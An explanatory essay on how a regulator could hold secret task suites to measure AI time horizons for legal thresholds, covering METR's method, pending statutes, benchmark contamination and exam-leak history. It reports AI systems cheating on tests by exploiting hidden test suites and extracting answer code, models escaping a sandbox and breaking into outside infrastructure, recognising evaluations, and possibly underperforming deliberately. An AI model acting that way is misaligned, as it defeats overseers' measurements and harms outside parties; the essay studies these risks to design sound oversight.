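# Regulator-held task suites for legally binding measurements of AI time horizons

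## What is an AI time horizon, and why would a law need its own tasks to measure it?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

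Time horizons are appealing partly because they are measured in hours of human work, a unit that covers both weak and strong systems and that a legislator can understand without knowing much about the tests. Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a system gets right, which stops being informative once systems get nearly everything right. Percentages also give no good way to compare a weak system from 2019 with a strong one from 2025, because hardly any single test suits both.

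A law could therefore use the time horizon. For example, a statute could require extra safety measures from any firm whose system passes a 40-hour horizon, or ban the release of such a system. The horizon at which the duty or ban begins is the threshold. But a time horizon is defined only relative to a particular set of tasks, and once market access depends on the result, someone has to own that set and be accountable for it. With a regulator-held task suite, a public body (or a body acting for one) would hold the tasks, the scoring programs and the human completion times, and keep them from the firms whose systems it measures.

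### How the number comes out of the tests

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours.

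To measure how long each task takes a human, METR first paid skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed in 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. For a minority of tasks, METR had no usable timings and used estimates instead.

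The AI system then attempts the same tasks. METR wraps the model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs it step by step, and makes several independent runs per task. Kwa and colleagues used about eight, while METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists six. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a cut-off that matches human performance and counts anything above it as a success.

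The last step is to fit a curve of success against human time. Write t for the human time of a task in hours and p for the probability that the system succeeds at it. The model is a logistic regression:

logit p = a − b · log₂(t)

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each AI system has its own fitted values of a and b. Every time the human time doubles, the log-odds of success fall by b. At the 50% horizon, p is one half, so the odds are 1, the logit is 0, and log₂(t) = a/b. The horizon is therefore 2^(a/b) hours. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability, and h is the horizon. With base-2 logarithms, β is b and a is b · log₂(h).

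Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.6. Then a = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

For the 16-hour task, the logit is 1.8 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.6, a probability of about 35%. For the 80% horizon, the logit of 0.8 is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (1.8 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 0.69 and t is about 1.6 hours.

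Because the slope is gentle, a system with an 8-hour horizon still completes one in five 40-hour tasks and fails one in seven tasks that would take a person an hour. For this system, a threshold of 8 hours at 50% success is equivalent to one of 1.6 hours at 80%, so a statute that named a number of hours without a success rate would have no definite meaning. The slope in this illustration is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

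Lawmakers might prefer a higher success rate than 50%, since a system that fails half the time sounds harmless, but horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure. With the same b, the 99% horizon of the 8-hour system is under two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

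### What the number does not mean

An 8-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 8 hours, but it is most often misread as meaning that an AI agent can run unattended for 8 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system may finish an 8-hour task well within a morning. Running for days on an easy task doesn't lengthen a system's horizon, and neither does stringing short tasks together. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

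A model's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Choosing different tasks of the same length could therefore have produced a noticeably different horizon.

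A time horizon also depends on which people and which work are used to measure it. The baseliners are closer to new hires or freelancers than to employees who know the project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas ordinary work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is enormous. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times longer than the one implied by OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam got the long figures by converting scores on another capability index into METR hours, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolation than against METR's direct measurements. Still, there is little dispute about the direction of the gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on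 the tidier tasks of METR's original suite.

A legal threshold can still work despite this limitation, as long as the time horizon is not treated as a measure of general ability, just as a speed limit is useful without being a measure of dangerous driving. The law must refer to performance on a specified kind of task under specified conditions.

### Where measurement stood in November 2026

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In the original paper the leading model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

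A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that pace held, it would rise from 27 hours to one working month (167 hours, by METR's convention) in a little over nine months, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected that milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend could change, but so far it has accelerated. A regulator's suite that can measure today's systems may therefore be too easy by the time a statute takes effect.

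In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and a benchmark that the model had nearly exhausted. That measurement could not have settled whether the model fell under a ban starting at 24 hours.

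The harder tasks in the November update improved measurement at the top of the scale, but only for work that a program can score. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. A binding measurement would probably have to leave such tasks out at first, because a firm could dispute every human grade.

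### What the laws let a government measure

As of 5 December 2026, the main statutes on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) contain no time-horizon threshold. Their thresholds are based on training compute and sometimes on revenue. A less prominent statute or a regulator's secondary rules might contain a time-horizon threshold.

The EU AI Act comes closest to having a place for a time horizon. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and so is subject to extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The legal test, however, is whether the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may judge this from benchmarks and indicators, including the model's level of autonomy, and can update the indicators by delegated act. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can also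 run its own evaluations. A time horizon could therefore become an indicator under EU law without a new statute, though a firm could then challenge the classification and the measurement behind it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains that firms design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain some power to verify their claims. A firm may choose a time horizon as one of its published thresholds, but the state does not set the number or hold the tasks. New York's RAISE Act and a similar framework in Illinois follow the Californian approach, with duties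 to publish safety plans and report incidents. In all three states, the easiest way to add a time horizon to the law would be to amend the definition of who it covers.

The federal bills of 2026 go further, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a horizon could be one of the evaluations that inform a decision to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a horizon could trigger a review or be one of the tests for approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit needs a measure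 of growth, and the horizon's doubling time is an obvious candidate.

Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons would double five times in that period, so a 27-hour horizon would grow by a factor of 32, to about five working months. This is not a forecast, but a regulator would have to begin building long tasks well before its powers took effect.

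The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits. A time horizon threshold could quantify one of these traits. A wrong measurement would matter most under this bill, because the consequence is a ban and a 50% horizon on software tasks is a rather indirect sign of superintelligence.

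### Why a firm's own score will not do

A legislature might avoid all this by adopting a figure that the laboratories already produce. An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 is a good test of that idea, because both firms appeared to offer data in good faith and neither was under legal pressure.

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI published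 loss figures for 13 of its models. From these, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

OpenAI had measured all 13 models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. That is sensible for a firm tracking itself, because no outside party could have leaked the text into a training set, but it is a poor basis for a rule that applies to several firms. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but the two firms' numbers could not be compared directly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each laboratory measures on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes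 of the curves can be compared. A limit of "no lower than 0.85" would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kaplan's main objection was that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of the reply, lists the examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have restrained the weaker model first.

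The firm can also manipulate its perplexity figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch something that crude but worry about subtler versions, such as odd changes to how a model splits text into pieces. They still support the proposal on balance. They also think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one shared dataset for all the companies, which is a reason not to dismiss loss too quickly.

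The secrecy of a private codebase depends on who holds the test, so a regulator could keep a text corpus for measuring pretraining loss secret just as it could keep tasks secret. The corpus would also be cheaper, since nobody has to time people reading it, but it could not be used to measure the finished system. Time horizons include the effects of reinforcement learning because the tests run on the trained model with its tools, and their units do not depend on any firm's file formats. However, a model can underperform on a task deliberately or because the scaffold suits it badly, and pretraining loss is less exposed to that problem.

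Relying on access to a firm's private data instead of a common test also has limits. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which may well be true. But a court reviewing a ban, or a competitor asking whether the same standard applied to it, would have little evidence with which to check the conclusions.

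A law that cannot rely on the firms' scores could hire METR, which is independent and publishes its analysis code and raw results, or borrow its methods. But METR does not promise to measure every important model. It warns on its results page that it may skip releases entirely, and in the spring of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks even when little goes wrong. METR also revises its results. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements. This was good research practice, but it would be a problem if a firm had withdrawn a product because of the earlier figure. A law therefore cannot make METR's figures binding while leaving METR free to change them whenever the science improves.

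### The demands on a binding suite

First, the tasks would need to be secret, because a developer that trains on them, or on close copies, raises its system's score without raising the ability that the score is supposed to measure. METR already requires any company that runs an open model for it to retain no data from its private tasks. Developers usually want high scores, but a firm facing a legal threshold would want a low one, and could use knowledge of the tasks to train a system to fail them.

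The human times also have to be accurate, because the horizon is expressed in them. An error that doubles every human time doubles the horizon, even though the AI system hasn't changed. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the suite it released in January 2026, and estimated the others.

Measurements are hard to compare over time because, as horizons grow, the custodian has to keep replacing the tasks it holds. When METR moved to that January suite, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR could reasonably say that the new figure lay within the old confidence interval, but that would be little help to a firm that went from legal to illegal because the tasks changed.

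Repeatability means that a second competent tester, using the same tasks and the same AI model, should get a result on the same side of the threshold. The choice of scaffold can change the result. So can the choice of curve fitted to the data, as Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's data with more flexible statistical models. Researchers can report the range of results, but a regulator has to choose a procedure in advance and stick to it.

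The firm must also be able to contest the result. It will want to check whether a task was broken, whether the scoring program rejected a correct answer, and whether the people who set the human time were skilled enough, and the most direct way is to look at the tasks. But the custodian can no longer safely use any task the firm has seen to measure that firm's next system. Once horizons pass a day, each replacement takes many hours of skilled work before anyone is timed on it.

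## Why would the tasks have to be secret?

Knowledge of the tasks can move a measured horizon in either direction. Leaks usually raise it, which could trigger a ban on a system whose true horizon is below the threshold. But a firm facing a legal ceiling, unlike one competing on a leaderboard, would want to use its knowledge of the tasks to lower the measured horizon.

### Tasks in the training data

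SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can stop being useful when everyone can read it. It consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. Each pairs a bug report with the fix that the project adopted, and a program scores a model's fix by running tests on it. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

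One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns per problem, looking for details they could only have learned in training. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for some of the tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identifier to recall details of the fix, including the line numbers.

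The other reason was broken scoring. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct fixes. Contamination and broken scoring also made each other worse. One task's tests required a parameter that the problem statement never mentioned, but GPT-5.2 had learned it from the project's release notes. A fault like that lowers the score of a model that wasn't trained on the project's history, but not the score of a contaminated model.

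How much a leak raises a model's scores depends on how much of the leaked material the model trains on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small open model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six entire benchmarks. It scored an average of 10.8 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On two of them, it beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

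An 11-point rise in success rate can add hours to a measured time horizon. Suppose a system has an 8-hour horizon and a slope b of 0.6, and a leak raises its success on 8-hour tasks from 50% to 61%. The log-odds rise by ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, so if the leak raises them equally at every length, the horizon grows by 0.45/0.6 ≈ 0.75 doublings, to about 13.4 hours. That is nearly three months of progress at the pace METR measured in November 2026, and it would put the system over a 10-hour threshold when its true horizon is 8 hours.

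A regulator couldn't correct for leaked test questions by subtracting a standard amount from every score, because leaks inflate some developers' scores much more than others'. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models (models fresh from pretraining) a few solved examples and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers, including 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four to last, but lowered the average of DeepSeek's model by only 1.5 points. This penalty is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two developers.

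### Training on imitations

A custodian can keep its tasks out of training data by never publishing them, provided nobody leaks them. This is necessary, but it doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the precaution it gets past, and argues that a private test set stops only the simplest kind, in which the task itself is in the training data. A model may know the answer to a private task based on a published case study because the case study was in its training data. A task that asks for a prediction no longer tests prediction once the outcome is in the training data. A system that has practised a familiar pattern also has an advantage on a new task that follows it.

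This last kind is probably the most serious for a regulator, because the law has to include some public description of what is tested. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer, 2026) studied training examples that have the same content as a test question but different wording, which standard filters miss. Training on these examples raised accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark by up to 22 points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had learned the style of the test more than the skill. On the arithmetic above, a 22-point gain would turn an 8-hour horizon into one of about 24 hours.

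*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that developers could train for METR's own suite. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data held only 14 tasks of that length. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and METR had published a description of each task in the collection that supplied them. A developer could therefore buy or generate similar tasks for training, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's measured horizon. The post doesn't accuse any firm of doing so, but objects that the suite measures skills developers were already working on for their own reasons.

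Having few tasks in a range can also lower a horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but on none between two and four, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. Only six tasks fell in the longer range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on those for safety reasons. If that is right, a firm can shorten its model's horizon without cheating, by not training the model on a skill that many of the suite's tasks require.

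A METR co-author of the original time-horizon paper disagreed with some of the post but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people over-read the results. The shortage now affects longer tasks. METR's early 2026 suite had 19 tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, as Cotra reports. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as any test ages, much of its useful information comes from the few items that remain hard and uncontaminated. So a leak of five long tasks could do a regulator more damage than a leak of fifty short ones.

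Secrecy helps against imitation if it covers both the tasks and the mix of topics. The specification could list "software, machine-learning and security work" without revealing that most of the tasks near the threshold are security contests. Firms will reasonably object that they need to know what the law tests, but a description of the kinds of work should be enough.

### Tuning the scaffold

Tuning the scaffold is another way to fit a system to a test. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then runs the measurement on a separate, larger set. If it tuned the scaffold on the measurement tasks, the prompts and tools would suit the quirks of those tasks, and the measured horizon would rise without a matching gain on other work. A developer that knew the suite could do this tuning itself and supply the result as its recommended setup.

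A poorly matched scaffold lowers the measured horizon. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex coding tools. That is good practice when both sides want the system to perform at its best. Under a legal ceiling, however, the developer would benefit from a weak result, so the custodian would have to try several setups itself on development tasks that resemble the secret ones.

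### Recognising a test, and cheating on it

A system may also perform differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which can raise or lower its measured time horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. In August 2025, METR reported that GPT-5 recognised one of its inputs as a METR task. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it knows that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

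It is less clear how much recognition matters in practice. Reasoning models sometimes remark that they are in a test, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that they then behave much as they otherwise would, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same survey reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. These findings mostly concern how models behave, not how long a task they can complete, so they are weak evidence about time horizons in either direction.

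If the law sets a ceiling on time horizons, the worry is that a system will perform worse in testing than it could. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having AI models review its reasoning, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR's confidence also rested on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Many of the checks in its later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurances as well. Nothing suggests those assurances were false, but OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, whereas a regulator would be asking the same questions of a firm whose product depends on the answers.

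Even perfectly secret tasks contain things that a system can find out during the test. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol packaging exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and in another task extracting source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
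|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method makes sense for research, since a stolen answer isn't evidence that a system can do the task. But under a ceiling, a system that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a shorter horizon and is more likely to stay legal. A regulator might do better to rerun such tasks in a repaired environment and treat a measurement with many cheating attempts as void until the reruns are done.

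The custodian also has to protect the tasks from the AI system being tested. In July 2026, models under test on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into outside companies' infrastructure. Angulo and colleagues use this incident as their extreme example. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and the models' safety settings had been deliberately relaxed for the test. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so a custodian can't rely on a transcript alone as proof that its tasks stayed inside the sandbox.

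### What the Volkswagen case teaches

A firm that knows a test in advance can arrange to get a low result, as Volkswagen did with car emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a published driving cycle, with set speeds and a set duration. In September 2015 it accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars in the US with software that detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

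Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy, which the laboratory test would not have caught, by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen admitted to the software after the EPA and California refused to certify its diesel models for the next year without an explanation. A week after making its accusation public, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under normal driving conditions and would not announce those conditions in advance.

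The Volkswagen case shows how secrecy makes it harder for a firm to underperform on a test without harming its product. Volkswagen could sell a car that performed well on the road because the car had to be clean only during one recognisable test. Similarly, a firm that knows which tasks the regulator holds needs a system that does badly only on those. Without that knowledge, it has to make the system worse at a whole kind of work, such as coding, and customers will notice.

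But secrecy alone wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen from cheating. The steering wheel stays still in a laboratory test whatever the sequence of speeds, so the software could have recognised an unpublished cycle too. A secret task is also recognisable if it looks nothing like a customer's request, so the custodian needs tasks, accounts and patterns of use that resemble ordinary work.

The EPA also kept its published cycle for certification and used the unannounced tests to look for cheating. An AI regulator could do something similar by comparing a system's official result with its performance for ordinary paying customers. The comparison would be less decisive than it is for cars. Instruments measure exhaust directly, while a low score may mean that a system is underperforming or that it can't do the task. But a firm that advertises long autonomous projects to customers and shows a short horizon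 to the regulator should have to explain the difference.

### How existing tests hide their tasks

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Its first full version, from December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. Developers can learn what the test is like from the practice prompts, but only the hidden prompts count towards the grade.

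The ARC Prize Foundation splits its puzzles further. ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 test of reasoning about coloured grids, has 120 puzzles in a public evaluation set, 120 in a "semi-private" set and 120 in a private set. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set through their developers' servers, so those puzzles aren't fully secret, hence the name. The private set is for competition entries that run on a machine without internet access, so the puzzles never leave it.

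All these tests share that weakness. A model can't attempt a task without receiving it, and the most capable models usually run only on computers that their developer controls. METR makes about 1,000 runs in one time-horizon evaluation, with six runs of each task, so the whole suite passes through the provider's computers six times. Those computers receive each task's full materials, which may include an entire codebase for a long software task, and they also handle the model's step-by-step attempt to solve it. METR prohibits retaining data from its private tasks, but it relies on the hosting company's promise and can't directly check whether someone kept a log.

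A leaderboard can tolerate some of this risk, because a developer that trained on the logs would be risking its reputation for a few points. A firm under a ceiling has more at stake and could cheat more easily, since it would only have to recognise which traffic came from the regulator. The alternative is to run the model on computers that the custodian controls, as ARC Prize does with its competition entries. That protects the tasks much better, but the firm then has to trust the custodian with the model, which is probably the most valuable thing it owns.

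### The case for open tasks

The main advantage of open tasks is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

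Faults on this scale would make a legal measurement unreliable. Suppose 30% of tasks at every length reject every solution. The 8-hour system would then have a measured horizon of about 2.8 hours, because it would need to pass 71% of the sound tasks to reach 50% overall, and it does that only on tasks of about that length. OpenAI also found tests lax enough to pass incomplete fixes, which would raise the measured horizon. Timing people on the tasks should catch many of the impossible ones, since a task that no skilled person can pass produces no completion time. But the custodian loses this safeguard wherever it estimates completion times instead, as METR mostly did for its longest tasks.

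OpenAI's reviewers needed the problem statements, tests and reference solutions to find these faults, but other checks need much less. The readers who debated the METR post used only its published results and task lengths to refit the data with different curves, and they got a similar upward trend. A regulator could therefore get much of the reproducibility of open tasks by publishing its code and each task's results and length, but not the task's content.

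Trust is harder to replace, because if the tasks are secret, the public has to believe that they are fair. So does the firm, even if it has a right to see them after an adverse result. Showing the tasks only to the firm wouldn't fix the errors either, because a firm under a ceiling will report the faults that lengthen its horizon and has no reason to report the ones that shorten it. Rival firms and independent researchers would report those, but only if everyone can see the tasks.

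Outsiders can find errors in open tasks, but a law that requires measuring one system after another can't rely on such tasks for long. Once tasks are public, they enter training data and any firm can study them, so the test would already have stopped working by the time outsiders found its errors. The custodian can get much of the benefit of outside review later by publishing retired tasks. Until then, it would have to pay for audits like OpenAI's, in which five engineers independently reviewed each suspect task.

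### Between open and secret

One compromise is to write new tasks for every measurement and publish them afterwards. The provider's logs would then be nearly useless, because no task would be reused. The tasks would also need to be written privately, since a system may already be familiar with a task adapted from a public repository. OpenAI's own audits led it to call for original tasks by professional developers for this reason. However, new tasks are also the least tested. SWE-bench Verified still had all those faults after three experts had reviewed each problem, and a regulator using new tasks would discover such faults during a legal dispute. New tasks also don't stop a developer from training on the general pattern. They would work better as a portion of each measurement. If a system does much better on older secret tasks than on new ones of the same length, the older ones have probably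 leaked.

Generating variants of existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the variants, and that Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drop suggests that the models had overfitted to the originals, though some of it could also come from the variants being harder. Ruling that out would require timing people on both versions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that freshly generated questions in machine learning and finance were harder to guess from memory than those in existing benchmarks. Those questions are short, however, and changing a week-long software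 project enough to matter may take nearly as much work as writing a new one. People would also have to be timed again on every variant whose changes affect how long the work takes.

The third option, a public practice set beside a secret one, suits a legal test best, and AILuminate already uses it. Firms can check that their systems connect properly, see how the scoring works and raise objections to the format before anything depends on the result. The custodian can tune scaffolds on the public tasks without exposing the secret ones. It can also detect likely cheating, because a system that does far better on the practice tasks than on secret tasks of similar length has probably trained on the practice tasks.

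But firms could also use a practice set as a template for imitations, and Spiesberger and colleagues' results imply that training on it could raise scores on the secret tasks too. A firm subject to a ceiling has no reason to raise its scores, but it could use the public tasks to teach a system to recognize the regulator's tests. The custodian can limit both problems by filling the practice set with retired tasks, keeping it small, and choosing its topics without regard to their share of the secret set. Firms would then learn the format and the scoring, but little about which skills determine a result near the threshold.

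## What has high-stakes human testing learned from leaked questions?

Exam boards have been trying to keep questions secret from motivated candidates for much longer than anyone has tested AI agents, and their failures are well documented because several ended in court. Anyone keeping AI tasks secret would face many of the same problems, but some of the boards' best defences work only because there are many candidates and their memories are imperfect.

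### Five leaks

In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing company, introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many graduate schools require. Software picked each question from a pool based on the candidate's earlier answers. ETS could offer the test almost every day because, in theory, no two candidates would get the same questions, but it used a single pool for about eleven months before switching to a second.

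Kaplan, a test-preparation company, had 22 employees take the test in the second half of 1994 and report what they remembered. Chief Judge Motz (1997) recounts in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* that 18 of them took it after the switch, over about six weeks, and that Kaplan compiled a list of roughly 200 questions. The list covered 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

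ETS found out that Kaplan had memorised GRE questions only because Kaplan handed over a list of them. ETS's president said there was no evidence that the leak had affected anyone's results, so the response concerned future tests. ETS suspended the computerised GRE for a week, cut the number of test dates until August 1995, began rotating its question pools and wrote new ones faster. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that ETS also sued Kaplan, which settled for $150,000 and promised not to memorise the questions again.

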